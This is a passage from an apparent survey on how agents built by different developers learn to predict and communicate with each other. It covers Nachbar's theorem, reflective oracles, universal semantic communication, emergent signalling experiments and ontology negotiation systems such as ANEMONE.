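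The theorem concerns repeated games in which neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the others. If the players care enough about early rounds, neutral lists cannot both let each player learn to predict every policy on the other's list and include each player's best policy. For some games, including Matching Pennies and Battle of the Sexes, this holds however patient the players are. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places, so the result applies to partners with largely shared interests as well as to opponents.

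Matching Pennies shows how the proof works. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Let *s* be any deterministic policy for the first player. The second player has a policy *s*′ that always shows the opposite of what *s* will show. Against *s*′, the first player loses every round, but could have broken even on average by tossing the coin. So if *s* is the first player's best policy, that player must have been convinced that the second would never use *s*′. But *s*′ is only *s* with the moves renamed, so a neutral list that includes *s* also includes *s*′, which the first player ruled out.

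Randomising does not avoid the difficulty, because if a randomised policy is a best response, so is each deterministic policy it mixes, and the argument applies to those.

The agent with types A and B illustrates the same conflict. Both types ignore the past, but the agent's own policy counts every left and right it has seen. If its partner used the same method and the same types, neither agent would have a hypothesis that described the other. Agents can add policies with longer memories to their lists, but they then need still more complex policies to use those lists. Nachbar concludes in the published version of 1997 that each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) extends this result to a broader class of beliefs.

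The theorem shows that caution alone cannot ensure that players learn to predict each other, though they may still succeed in particular cases. Players who do succeed must have started with beliefs that were already partly compatible. Observation can add a great deal to what two agents have in common, but under these assumptions it cannot supply all of it.

### Agents that model each other

Adding the missing policies to the agents' lists can make further additions necessary, as Meulemans and colleagues describe. Agent 1 works out its best policy for the partners on its list. If agent 2's list lacks that policy, agent 2 adds it. The longer list changes agent 2's predictions and may change its own best policy. If it does, agent 1 has to add the new policy, which changes agent 1's best policy, and the process repeats. The lists would have to form a fixed point, meaning that they already contain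 the best policies of the agents that use them. The agents do not reach one by simulating each other, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) offers a theoretical solution. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute alone. A reflective oracle takes a number *p* and a program *M*, which may itself consult the oracle. It answers 1 if the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than *p*, and 0 if that probability is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

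The oracle avoids a paradox by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

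An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1 without simulating its partner. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the average rewards of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2

and asks whether this is greater than one half. If the rewards are 0.6 for action 0 and 0.8 for action 1, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes action 1. The rewards may depend on a partner who is asking the oracle a similar question at the same time. All that matters is that the oracle's answers are consistent with each other.

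In Matching Pennies, the oracle's only consistent answers are random. If its answers always led the first player to show heads, the second player would do better with tails, and then the first would do better with tails too. Each player therefore shows heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium.

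### From one choice to learning

Leike and colleagues extended this from single choices to agents that learn. Their class contains every policy that a program can compute with coin flips and a reflective oracle. Some programs never finish, which leaves part of the probability over actions unassigned, and the oracle assigns the rest consistently. The class includes all ordinary computable policies and the best policies of Bayesian agents who are uncertain about the whole class. Each such agent therefore has a grain of truth about the others, meaning that it gives their actual policies a nonzero probability.

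They also proved that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that approach the right answers but cannot determine how close it has come. The program builds a tree of partial oracles. At level *k*, each partial oracle answers the first *k* questions on a list of all possible questions, to a precision of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The program checks their consistency by running the relevant machines for *k* steps, and backtracks whenever it reaches a dead end. The proof therefore gives a way to approximate the oracle as well as showing that it exists, though the method is still very far from practical.

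Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, completed the argument for the kind of game that Kalai and Lehrer had studied. They constructed a mixture that gives every policy in the class some weight and is itself in the class. If Bayesian players use this mixture to predict each other in a known repeated game, then for any margin ε > 0, their play eventually stays close to an equilibrium where nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy, though the theorem does not give a time by which this happens. Wyeth and colleagues also showed that the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, which Leike and colleagues had thought necessary.

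Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class violates one of the conditions for neutrality. It contains randomised policies that have no deterministic counterpart in the class. One of them goes through a numbered list of programs. In round *t* it queries the oracle for the move that program *t* is more likely to make, then makes the other move. No deterministic policy in the class can match it in every round, because each one is on the list and the two will differ in the round with that policy's number.

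An agent that does not know the game may also have a grain of truth and never test it, because it believes experiments are too dangerous. Leike and colleagues construct such a case in Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could win every round by reversing the first player's pattern. But each believes that any departure from its routine will probably bring zero reward forever. Neither sees anything that contradicts this belief, so both keep to their routines.

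Thompson sampling solves this by forcing the agent to explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response approaches 1, even if none of them knew at the start that the others existed. However, the theorem compares an agent's policy with the best one still available at that point. If exploration has already caused a partner to stop cooperating permanently, the agent can still meet this standard by responding as well as it can to that partner.

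### What the shared oracle supplies

These results assume that all the agents consult the same reflective oracle, which gives them a lot in common. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for any Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. In a lever game with two identical levers, one oracle leads both players to the left lever and another leads both to the right. Agents with a common oracle coordinate at their first meeting because the oracle already determines their convention. If each agent had a different oracle, they might choose different levers every time.

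Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that a common oracle for separate players is hard to justify. They suggest it may be a reasonable model for members of one culture or parts of a single mind. Neither description fits agents from unrelated developers very well.

A common oracle matters less if only one of the agents is idealised. The class includes ordinary computable policies whichever oracle defines it, so an agent with any reflective oracle could learn to predict a partner that runs on an ordinary computer. But real agents have no oracle. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

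### Learning about a partner from one's own choices

In work on reflective oracles, an agent usually treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agents assign probabilities to whole universes that include the agents themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. They replace the reflective oracle with a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason consistently about universes containing other agents that use it.

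An agent can also use its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose, if the two are similar. In the example of the programmers who each decide whether to open a disk to public use, suppose that both get 3 if both open and 1 if both refuse. If only one opens, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. Let *q* be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent. The average payoff is 3*q* for opening and *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, for refusing, so opening is better if *q* is greater than two thirds.

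Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because they evaluate an action only by what it causes, and the agent's choice does not cause the partner's. Whatever the partner does, the agent scores one point more by refusing. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, which also takes into account what the agent's choice reveals about the partner's. The two theories lead to opposite choices even when the partner is an exact copy of the agent.

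For agents built separately, much depends on whether *q* is high enough. Meulemans and colleagues note that agents might resemble each other because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they independently discovered the same solution. Only the second reason may apply to agents from different developers. The language models that chose opposite light codes in Cat and Dog show how easily an agent can overestimate such a resemblance.

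### The language of the hypotheses

An agent that considers every computable policy still has to decide how much weight to give each one. A common choice is the Solomonoff prior, which favours policies with short descriptions:

*w*(π) = 2<sup>−*K*(π)</sup>

Here *K*(π) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the policy π. The length depends on the programming language, so agents with different description languages start with different priors. In the maze example, "follow the corridor to its end" may be a very short program for the agent that describes the maze by corridors, while the agent that describes it by cells has to define a corridor first.

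The difference between the priors has a limit. Suppose that someone can write an interpreter for language 2 in language 1, and that it takes *c* bits. Any program in language 2 then becomes a program in language 1 if the interpreter is placed in front of it. For every policy,

*K*<sub>1</sub>(π) ≤ *K*<sub>2</sub>(π) + *c*, and therefore *w*<sub>1</sub>(π) ≥ 2<sup>−*c*</sup> *w*<sub>2</sub>(π)

The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for language 1, so the two priors differ by at most a constant factor that does not depend on the policy. If one agent gives its partner's policy a positive prior, so does the other, and both will eventually learn to predict the partner, even without a common description language.

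But the constant can be enormous. With an interpreter of only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the agents' priors can differ by a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. By the earlier bound, the agent with the less suitable language may make up to 1,000 extra bits of prediction error. Ten rounds of left or right provide little evidence against such a prior, because a hypothesis that predicts all ten moves with certainty gains a factor of only 1,024 over one that treats them as coin tosses. It would need 1,000 correct predictions to overcome a disadvantage of 2<sup>1000</sup>, and most partners will not stay for that many rounds. In short meetings, agents therefore depend heavily on having a language in which their partner's policy is simple.

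### Hypotheses that leave something open

All these methods require each hypothesis to assign a probability to every action the partner might take. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as a possible answer to the grain-of-truth problem, because it permits partial models. A partial model specifies some things about the partner and leaves the rest open. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the possibilities left open.

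In the example with types A and B, the partner played left 60% of the time and both types were false. The partial hypothesis "the partner plays left at least half the time, whatever has happened before" would have been true. It is enough to make left the safer choice, even though it leaves out exactly how often the partner plays left and why. An agent that relied on it would have matched its partner in 60% of rounds, compared with 40% for the agent that became almost certain of type B.

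## Working out what messages mean by trial and feedback

An agent that only watches its partner may never learn how to ask it for something. For example, a printer will print for any computer that sends documents in the right format, but a computer that does not know the format could watch an idle printer forever without learning it. To find the format, the computer has to send something and see what happens.

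Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication I*, asked whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. In an early draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), they imagined a human who receives a radio message from an extraterrestrial. The two could never be sure they meant the same things. If the extraterrestrial consistently used "left" for "right" and "clockwise" for "counter-clockwise", the conversation might still make perfect sense to both. Juba and Sudan therefore judged communication by what it achieves, not by whether both sides mean the same things by their words.

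### Users, servers and goals

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended this idea to goals of every kind. The user is the agent that has a goal, and the server is the partner whose help it needs. An imaginary referee looks at the state of the world and decides whether the user has succeeded. In the printing example, the computer is the user, the printer is the server, and the referee looks at the paper. The referee cannot judge the messages, because the right message depends on the printer.

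In the simplest version, the computer must print one bit, 0 or 1, in each round. One printer prints the bit it receives and another prints the opposite. A computer that knows which printer it has can use either. But if it does not know and never finds out what the printer produced, no strategy works with both. If it learns whether the last bit came out correctly, it can assume it has the first printer until a failure, then assume it has the second.

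A server is helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it, whatever has happened beforehand. A universal user is a strategy that achieves the goal with every server in a given class of helpful servers. The computer that switches after a failure is universal for the class of two printers. The theory mostly concerns goals made up of an endless series of tasks, such as print jobs. The user achieves such a goal if it fails only a finite number of times.

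### Sensing

The computer can switch at the right moment because it has sensing, the ability to tell from its own observations whether the interaction is progressing towards its goal. Goldreich and colleagues represent sensing as a function of what the user has observed, which gives 1 for progress and 0 for a lack of it. It must have two properties:

- **Safety:** if the user is failing to achieve its goal, sensing keeps returning to 0, so a failing strategy cannot look successful forever.
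- **Viability:** with a suitable strategy and server, sensing gives 0 only a finite number of times, so a working strategy eventually stops looking like a failure.

Neither property is useful alone, because a function that always gives 0 is safe and one that always gives 1 is viable. A printer's "job complete" light would be viable but not safe if it also came on after the printer produced pages of gibberish.

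Even if every possible partner is helpful, a user needs safe sensing, a check for failure that does not depend on the partner's good intentions. A helpful server may help only users whose messages begin with a particular long prefix, and do anything with the rest. Goldreich and colleagues used such servers to prove that if sensing detects failure within a fixed time for a broad enough class of helpful servers, it also does so for every other server, including useless ones.

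In Juba and Sudan's original problem, a user with limited computing power wants a far more powerful server to answer a hard yes-or-no question. The user can check the answer through an interactive proof, in which it asks the server a series of random questions that would almost certainly expose a wrong answer. Juba and Sudan showed that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For any problem outside PSPACE, the user can't check answers this way, and for every user there is a server that would help someone else but misleads that user.

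### Trying every interpretation

The main theorem concerns a class of servers, each of which can help some strategy on a list. That strategy must come with sensing that is viable with the server in question and safe with every server in the class. If so, there is a universal user, which works as follows:

1. List the candidate strategies, each of which embodies one interpretation of the server's language.
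2. Follow the first strategy for a grace period and ignore any bad signs, because earlier messages may have left the server in a confused state.
3. After the grace period, keep the strategy for as long as sensing gives 1.
4. When sensing gives 0, discard the strategy and start the next one.

Safety ensures that the user eventually leaves any failing strategy, and viability ensures that it keeps a suitable one once it reaches it. Since the suitable strategy has a definite place on the list, the user tries only a finite number of others first. If sensing sometimes gives a false alarm, the user may discard the right strategy, so it has to return to earlier ones. Goldreich and colleagues suggest the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which returns to every strategy infinitely often.

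A server that can help some other computer can also help this user. The other computer's behaviour is a program, so it is somewhere on the list. When the user runs that program, the server receives the same messages it would have received from the other computer, and it responds in the same way because its responses don't depend on who the sender is. The user needs enough computing power to run the program, but it does not need to recognise that it has found the server's language.

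### Succeeding without feedback

Sensing is necessary for one-shot goals, where the user has a single session and must detect that it has succeeded before it stops. Any universal user for such a goal already contains a sensing function, which is its rule for when to stop.

With an unlimited number of sessions, a user can sometimes succeed without any feedback. Goldreich and colleagues give an example in which a session succeeds if the right message reaches the world, even if other messages reach it too. In session n, the user tries the first n strategies on its list. If the 37th strategy works, every session from the 37th onwards succeeds, although the user never learns which strategy worked. Similarly, a computer could print each document in more and more formats and leave the reader to find the legible copy.

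### The cost of an unknown format

Suppose the printer's format depends on 20 settings, each either on or off, and the printer produces nothing unless all are right. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one attempt per second, trying them all takes about 12 days, and with 30 settings it takes 34 years.

No general strategy can avoid this growth. To prove it, Goldreich and colleagues considered servers that ignore every message without the right password. These servers are helpful, because they help any user that has the password. Suppose the password is 20 random bits. Each failed attempt rules out one password and reveals nothing about the others. After 524,288 attempts, half the number of possible passwords, there is at least a 50% chance that the user has not found the right one, so the expected number of failures is at least half of 524,288, or 262,144. So for any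 strategy, at least one password causes at least this many failures on average. The guaranteed number of failures is smaller if the referee can postpone its verdict, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the password.

The user can save time by trying likely formats first. If its first guess is right, the rest of the list adds no time. The order of the list therefore works much like a prior over partner types.

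How well this works depends on whether the server's designer had similar expectations. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala studied servers that a user cannot tell apart until it can communicate with them. They showed that a user can learn to communicate quickly with all of them only if a single set of expectations about typical users makes every server easy to reach. Agents therefore don't need a common language, but to start communicating quickly they need some shared expectations about what a newcomer will try.

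### Learning more from each mistake

Goldreich and colleagues conjectured that for some natural classes of servers, the overhead would be proportional to the logarithm of the right strategy's position on the list. The base-2 logarithm of one million is about 20. Juba and Vempala confirmed that universal users with much lower overhead exist for some simple goals in which each session lasts one round and sensing reports failures immediately.

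They did this by showing that the problem is equivalent to online learning. An online learner repeatedly receives an input, predicts the correct output and finds out whether it was right. A learner that never makes more than *m* mistakes can serve as a universal user that makes at most *m* + 1 errors, and a universal user can also serve as a learner.

One class of strategies that a user can learn efficiently consists of linear threshold rules. The user receives *n* numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, and replies 1 if

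*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub> ≥ *c*

and 0 otherwise. It does not know the weights *w* or the threshold *c* that the server requires. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with *n* and with the number of bits in each weight, but the number of mistakes grows only polynomially. With just two possible replies, a user that learns that 0 was wrong knows that 1 was right. It can then discard every combination of weights and threshold that would have produced 0, which may be a large share of those remaining. A wrong password rules out only itself.

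This advantage shrinks when replies are longer. Suppose the user must answer each 20-bit message with a 20-bit reply, and each bit of the reply depends on whether certain positions in the message contain an odd or even number of 1s. If the user learns only that a reply was wrong, it may make more than 524,000 errors before it finds the rule. Juba and Vempala showed that if the feedback also identifies one incorrect bit, the user can find the rule with at most 20<sup>2</sup>, or 400, errors. A developer who wants unfamiliar agents to be able to use a system should therefore make its error messages specific.

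### Mistakes the user can survive

A universal user makes mistakes while it searches, so it must be able to recover from them. For this reason, a server counts as helpful only if the right strategy still works after any earlier messages. A bank that permanently locks an account after three wrong passwords is not helpful in this sense, even though it serves customers who know their passwords. The same problem arises with a partner that never cooperates after a wrong first move.

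The search is less risky if the user can reset the server, because the effects of a bad message then end with the session. The user can also experiment on small tasks that don't matter, such as printing a one-line test page before a long report. Goldreich and colleagues proved that if the user can do both, the number of errors on real tasks can depend on the smallest tasks that expose the wrong strategies, rather than on the size of the real tasks.

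Goldreich and colleagues present their constructions as proof that communication is possible, and do not recommend implementing them. *Semantic Communication* (2009), a talk on the theory, listed as one of the main criticisms that trying every interpreter is slow. The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) said that the theory can guide the design of only simple systems, such as a server and a printer, but that it laid the foundation for later work on goal-oriented communication.

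### When both agents have goals

Unlike a printer, an agent from another developer may have goals of its own. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, argued that agents can communicate without a common language if their goals are verifiable and compatible. Goldreich and colleagues extended their theory to two agents with separate goals by treating each agent as a user and its partner as the server. Each agent can then follow a universal strategy for its own goal. Both succeed if each strategy also happens to be helpful to the other agent, even though neither knew the other's strategy in advance.

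That condition is hard to meet, because a universal strategy serves only the goal of the agent that uses it. In the disk-sharing dilemma, each programmer's agent might find a request that the other's agent understands, but neither programmer would then have a reason to grant the other's request. Goldreich and colleagues leave open which classes of agents have universal strategies that also help their partners.

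### Learning a query from examples

If two agents have compatible goals and know some of the same objects, one can teach the other what its messages mean much faster than the other could learn by blind trial. *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2023) describes a PhD student who wants to find senior researchers in a conference database. The database uses an unfamiliar ontology, so the student does not know which of its terms to search for. But the student can point to people from the same research group who are also in the database, giving one senior and one junior researcher in each example.

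The agent that runs the database looks up both people in its own records. In one of the methods tested, it adds a point to every property that only the senior researcher has and subtracts a point from every property that both have. Suppose it receives two examples:

| Example | Senior researcher's record | Junior researcher's record | Score for "reviewer" | Score for "committee member" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
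| 1 | Reviewer, committee member | Author | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Reviewer, committee member | Reviewer | 0 | 2 |

After the first example, "senior" could mean either reviewer or committee member. After the second, only "committee member" has a positive score, so the agent returns everyone listed as a committee member.

Kondylidis and colleagues tested this with artificial agents on both sides, using seven sets of conference data, each with its own ontology. After a handful of examples, over 80% of the results were correct, and the agents found around 90% of the entries they were looking for. A second method used formal logic to work out which properties the examples implied. After a few examples it began to miss more of the right entries, probably because the records were incomplete. If a senior researcher's record lacks the entry "committee member", the logical method rules out the right answer,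 while the scoring method only fails to add a point.

Although the agents knew nothing about each other's ontologies, they had a good deal of common ground. In the smaller version of the test, each pair of databases had about 300 entries with identical identifiers. Both agents knew which person in each example was relevant, and that the query concerned some property that all the relevant people had. Neither had any reason to mislead the other. Because of this common ground, a single example could rule out many interpretations, whereas a wrong guess at a password rules out only that password.

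### Success without a common meaning

Agents that succeed every time may still mean different things by their signals. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues tested this in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) with agents that invent their own signals. The sender sees a red or a green light and sends a signal. The receiver, in a separate room, then opens or closes a switch. The agents take turns in these roles and always receive the same reward as each other. Nobody tells them which action goes with which light, and the sender never sees what the receiver does.

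Suppose the switch should be open for red and closed for green. Two agents can then succeed every time with these habits:

| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving X | On receiving Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | X | Y | Closes | Opens |
| **Agent B** | Y | X | Opens | Closes |

When A sees red, it sends X and B correctly opens the switch. When B sees green, it also sends X and A correctly closes the switch. So A uses X to mean red when sending but treats it as green when receiving. A cannot detect this inconsistency because it has no information about which action suits which light.

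In 1,000 runs, the pairs learned to earn the full reward, but in about 40% of the runs the receiver never did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal. A third agent then joined each pair, and after another 10,000 rounds the average reward was only 0.80 out of 1. Pairs that understood each other adapted to the newcomer, but the others generally did not. For example, if agent A sent signal X for red and agent B sent it for green, the newcomer could not satisfy both.

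When three agents learned together from the start and all interacted with each other, they almost always settled on the same meanings, and a fourth agent could join easily. This follows from the structure of the game. Agent C reads signals from both A and B with one code, so A and B must send with the same code. A must also understand B's signals, so A has to read with that same code too. The same holds for the other two agents.

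The argument does not hold if two of the three agents never interact. In that case, Kondylidis and colleagues found in the experiment that misunderstandings returned in about half of all exchanges. Two agents from different developers could therefore learn their signals together with a third, which could leave once all three succeed with one another.

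## Agreeing on a vocabulary through ontologies and protocols

Agents can avoid much of this trial and error if their developers give them a shared vocabulary beforehand, or at least a procedure for building one. So far, however, developers have mostly standardised how messages are sent and formatted, which does not guarantee that agents will understand each other.

### Four layers of agreement

*Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems* (Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues, 2007) describes two agents that work for the news providers Moreover and Yahoo. A user asks Moreover's agent for basketball articles, and it passes the request to Yahoo's agent. Yahoo has such articles but files them under "NBA", the name of the American professional league.

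Suppose that the agents use KQML, the message language from the Knowledge Sharing Effort of the 1990s. The request then depends on four layers of agreement:

| Layer | In this message | Do the agents agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | A network connection that delivers the message | Yes |
| Message format | Labelled fields for the sender, receiver and content | Yes |
| Speech act | "ask-all", a request for every matching answer | Yes |
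| Meaning of the terms | "Basketball" | No |

Yahoo's agent can receive the message, read its fields and recognise it as a request, but it has no topic called Basketball. KQML also has a field for the name of the sender's ontology, but the name is useful only to a receiver that already has the ontology or can look it up.

This failure is obvious because Yahoo's agent does not recognize the word. A word that both agents recognize can cause more trouble. Reuters has a topic called "International" that includes UK news, which the BBC treats as domestic. If the BBC's agent took "International" to exclude UK news, neither agent would detect the misunderstanding.

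### Why one ontology did not prevail

Besides KQML, the Knowledge Sharing Effort produced the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a common formal language for message content, and Ontolingua, a project that helped people create ontologies to share. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents later specified its own message language, FIPA-ACL, which also relied on a shared ontology to fix the meaning of terms.

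A shared ontology works where developers can agree on it. Bailin and Truszkowski note in *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents* that standard ontologies have succeeded in well-bounded fields where people had strong reasons to agree. But standardization is slow, and an unofficial standard is often adopted instead of the official one.

Agreeing on an ontology is even harder on the open internet. An ontology suits a particular task, so an agent that adopts a general one may do its own job worse. Some providers don't want a common scheme. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, news providers deliberately classify their articles differently to stand out from competitors. Topics also appear and disappear, like Yahoo's "Asian Tsunami Disaster".

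Developers can instead let each agent keep its own ontology and write translations between the ontologies. With 20 ontologies there are 190 pairs to translate, and nobody knows in advance which pairs will be needed. FIPA proposed a central "ontology agent" to translate for the others, but this only moves the work to one place, and the other agents have to trust it.

### Explaining a concept only when needed

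Bailin and Truszkowski proposed that agents resolve differences in vocabulary when they meet, a process they called ontology negotiation. In their protocol, an agent that receives an unknown keyword looks for synonyms in WordNet, an online dictionary of word relations, and asks the sender to confirm its guess. If it finds no synonym, the sender offers one, or a more general term, some examples or a formal definition. Bailin and Truszkowski demonstrated the protocol with two scientific archives, one from NASA and one from the US ocean and weather agency.

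Van Diggelen and colleagues developed this idea into a system called ANEMONE. Its agents may begin with nothing in common except a concept that covers everything, such as "article" for news agents. They add to their common vocabulary only when a conversation fails, moving through three levels:

1. **Ordinary conversation.** The speaker replaces the concept it has in mind with the narrowest common concept that covers it, or tries a narrower term that the hearer might know. The hearer translates the term into the narrowest concept of its own that covers it.
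2. **Definition.** If the hearer does not know the term, the speaker defines it by its relations to concepts they have in common. For example, it may be narrower than one and have no members in common with another. The hearer accepts the definition if it can work out how the new concept relates to every concept it already has.
3. **Examples.** If the definition leaves gaps, the speaker sends examples of things that belong to the concept and things that do not. The hearer sorts them with its own classifiers, programs that decide whether an item belongs to a concept, and infers where the new concept fits.

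The agents then return to ordinary conversation. They move down the list only as far as necessary, because teaching by example takes the most computation. Each agent uses the learned concepts only to communicate and continues to store its knowledge in its own ontology, so developers don't have to rebuild an agent around someone else's concepts.

### Sound and lossless communication

The agents need a standard for a good translation so that they can decide when a conversation has failed. Van Diggelen and colleagues use two such standards. Let *I*(*c*) be the set of things that belong to concept *c*. Suppose the speaker means *c* and the hearer interprets this as its own concept *e*.

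- Communication is **sound** if *I*(*c*) ⊆ *I*(*e*), so that everything the speaker could mean really does belong to the hearer's concept.
- Communication is **lossless** if it is sound and the hearer has no narrower concept that would also have been sound.

Suppose a car rental agent tells a travel agent what kind of vehicle is waiting for a customer. If the rental agent means "sedan" and the travel agent understands "car", the translation is sound because every sedan is a car, but it loses the type of car. If the rental agent means "car" and the travel agent understands "sedan", the translation is unsound because the vehicle may be a hatchback.

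Whether the first translation counts as lossless depends on what the hearer could have understood instead:

| Speaker means | Hearer's own concepts | Hearer understands | Sound? | Lossless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | Vehicle, car | Car | Yes | Yes |
| Sedan | Vehicle, car, saloon | Car | Yes | No |
| Sedan | Vehicle, car | Vehicle | Yes | No |
| Car | Vehicle, sedan | Sedan | No | No |

In the first row, the detail is lost because the hearer has no concept that could record it, and further explanation would not help unless the hearer changed its ontology. In the second row, a better translation was available because the hearer has "saloon", the British word for a sedan.

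These definitions apply to statements of fact. For requests, the safe direction is reversed. If a customer wants a sedan and the rental agent understands "car", it may send a hatchback, but if the customer wants any car and the agent understands "sedan", the customer will still be satisfied. Agents that divide up work or place orders therefore need to know whether they are translating a statement or a request.

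The hearer cannot see what the speaker had in mind, so it detects lost information indirectly, by checking whether any of its own concepts are narrower than the term it received or partly overlap with it. If any are, the speaker may have meant one of them, and the hearer asks for a more specific term. The hearer can skip concepts for which the two agents already share a word, because the speaker would have used that word. For example, if the agents share the word "sedan", a hearer that receives "car" can conclude that the speaker did not specifically mean a sedan. Van Diggelen and colleagues proved that a message that passes this check is lossless, provided the agents have correctly worked out how their concepts relate.

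### Four news agents

A test of ANEMONE used agents for the news providers BBC, Moreover, Reuters and Yahoo, each with a small selection of its provider's real topics. Over two months the agents collected about 200 articles per topic and used them to train their classifiers.

When Yahoo's agent had to teach a topic by example, it sent articles that belonged to the topic and articles that did not. The receiving agent tested both sets against each of its own topics. It treated two topics as the same if its classifier accepted at least 75% of the articles that belonged and rejected at least 75% of those that did not. If the classifier accepted 40% or less of the articles that belonged, the agent concluded that the topics had nothing in common. Results in between meant that one topic was broader than the other or that the two overlapped.

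| Yahoo's topic | Hearer's topic | Examples accepted | Counterexamples rejected | Hearer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science News | Science (Reuters) | 76% | 100% | The same |
| NBA | Basketball (Moreover) | 100% | 51% | Basketball is broader |
| Sports News | Basketball (Moreover) | 47% | 70% | They overlap |
| Sports News | Tennis (Moreover) | 27% | 78% | Nothing in common |

The approach in the second row solves the original problem. When Yahoo's agent first described an NBA article as sports, Moreover's agent asked for a more specific term, because its own topic Basketball overlapped with sports. It then learned what "NBA" meant and filed the article under Basketball. Terms also spread between agents. Reuters' agent and Moreover's agent both learned "Science News" from Yahoo's agent, so when Reuters' agent later used the term with Moreover's agent, Moreover's agent understood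 it immediately.

The last row looks like a mistake. Moreover's agent will now assume that no article in Yahoo's sports section is about tennis, and it reached the same conclusion about boxing. In another trial, the BBC's agent concluded that its Science/Nature topic had nothing in common with Yahoo's Science News. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that such conclusions could be right, for example if Yahoo's sports section had no tennis, but they also suspect the classifiers, because each was trained only on its own provider's topics. The proof that communication is sound and lossless does not cover an agent with a wrong mapping.

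The agents had no topics in common, but they still needed other common ground. They could all open the same articles, in the same format and language. Yahoo's classifier was trained on English, so it would not have recognised the topic if a French agent had explained science with French articles. All the agents also followed the same negotiation procedure. Bailin and Truszkowski call the shared procedure in their own system "an ontology for ontology negotiation".

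### How small a vocabulary can be

Agents without shared examples can use a small set of basic terms instead. In *Optimal communication vocabularies in the presence of heterogeneous ontologies*, Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2004) assume that every agent can define its private concepts using basic terms such as "vehicle", "shelter" and "weighs more than one ton". These definitions are too long to send in every message, so the agents also need some short words in common.

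Two agents may need very few words in common. In one example, a phone dealer's agent has concepts for a green phone and a yellow phone, and a camper rental agent has concepts for three kinds of camper. The dealer's agent can tell the rental agent about its phones with one common word, "conveyance". It says that the item is not a conveyance, and the rental agent concludes that the item is not any kind of camper. The rental agent's ontology cannot represent anything else about phones, so by the definition above, nothing is lost. The vocabulary that two agents need therefore depends on what the hearer can represent, and may be much smaller than either ontology.

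In *Ontology Negotiation*, Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues use formal analysis to compare three protocols. All three give sound and lossless communication. In the simplest, the speaker teaches a new concept whenever the common vocabulary has no exact equivalent for it, even if a broader term would have been enough. Only the most refined protocol both avoids unnecessary teaching and keeps the vocabulary minimal.

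### Choosing between synonyms

In a large group, agents also have to choose which of several learned words to use. Suppose an English, a French and a Dutch agent each start with one word for cheese. If the English agent has taught "cheese" to the other two, the French agent can use either "cheese" or "fromage" with the Dutch agent, but the Dutch agent will immediately understand only "cheese".

Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2005), in *A decentralized approach for establishing a shared communication vocabulary*, simulated four strategies for this choice:

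- keep using one's own word
- use the word heard most recently
- use the word heard most often
- use the word heard most often, giving more weight to speakers with many contacts

Twenty agents that all kept their own words needed about 2,400 conversations before they all understood each other, because each agent had to learn every other agent's word. Groups whose agents adopted each other's words needed far fewer.

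The second and third strategies differed more in a group of 1,000. Agents that copied the most recent word quickly dropped most words but were still using nine after 100,000 conversations. Agents that copied the most frequent word all used the same one after about 35,000 conversations, when each had spoken about 35 times.

This success depended on every agent being able to talk to every other. In a network where agents averaged about three contacts and a few had up to 50, at least 140 words remained in use when agents copied the most frequent word. Most agents heard too few others to judge which word was common. Giving more weight to well-connected speakers helped, but the group still did not settle on one word.

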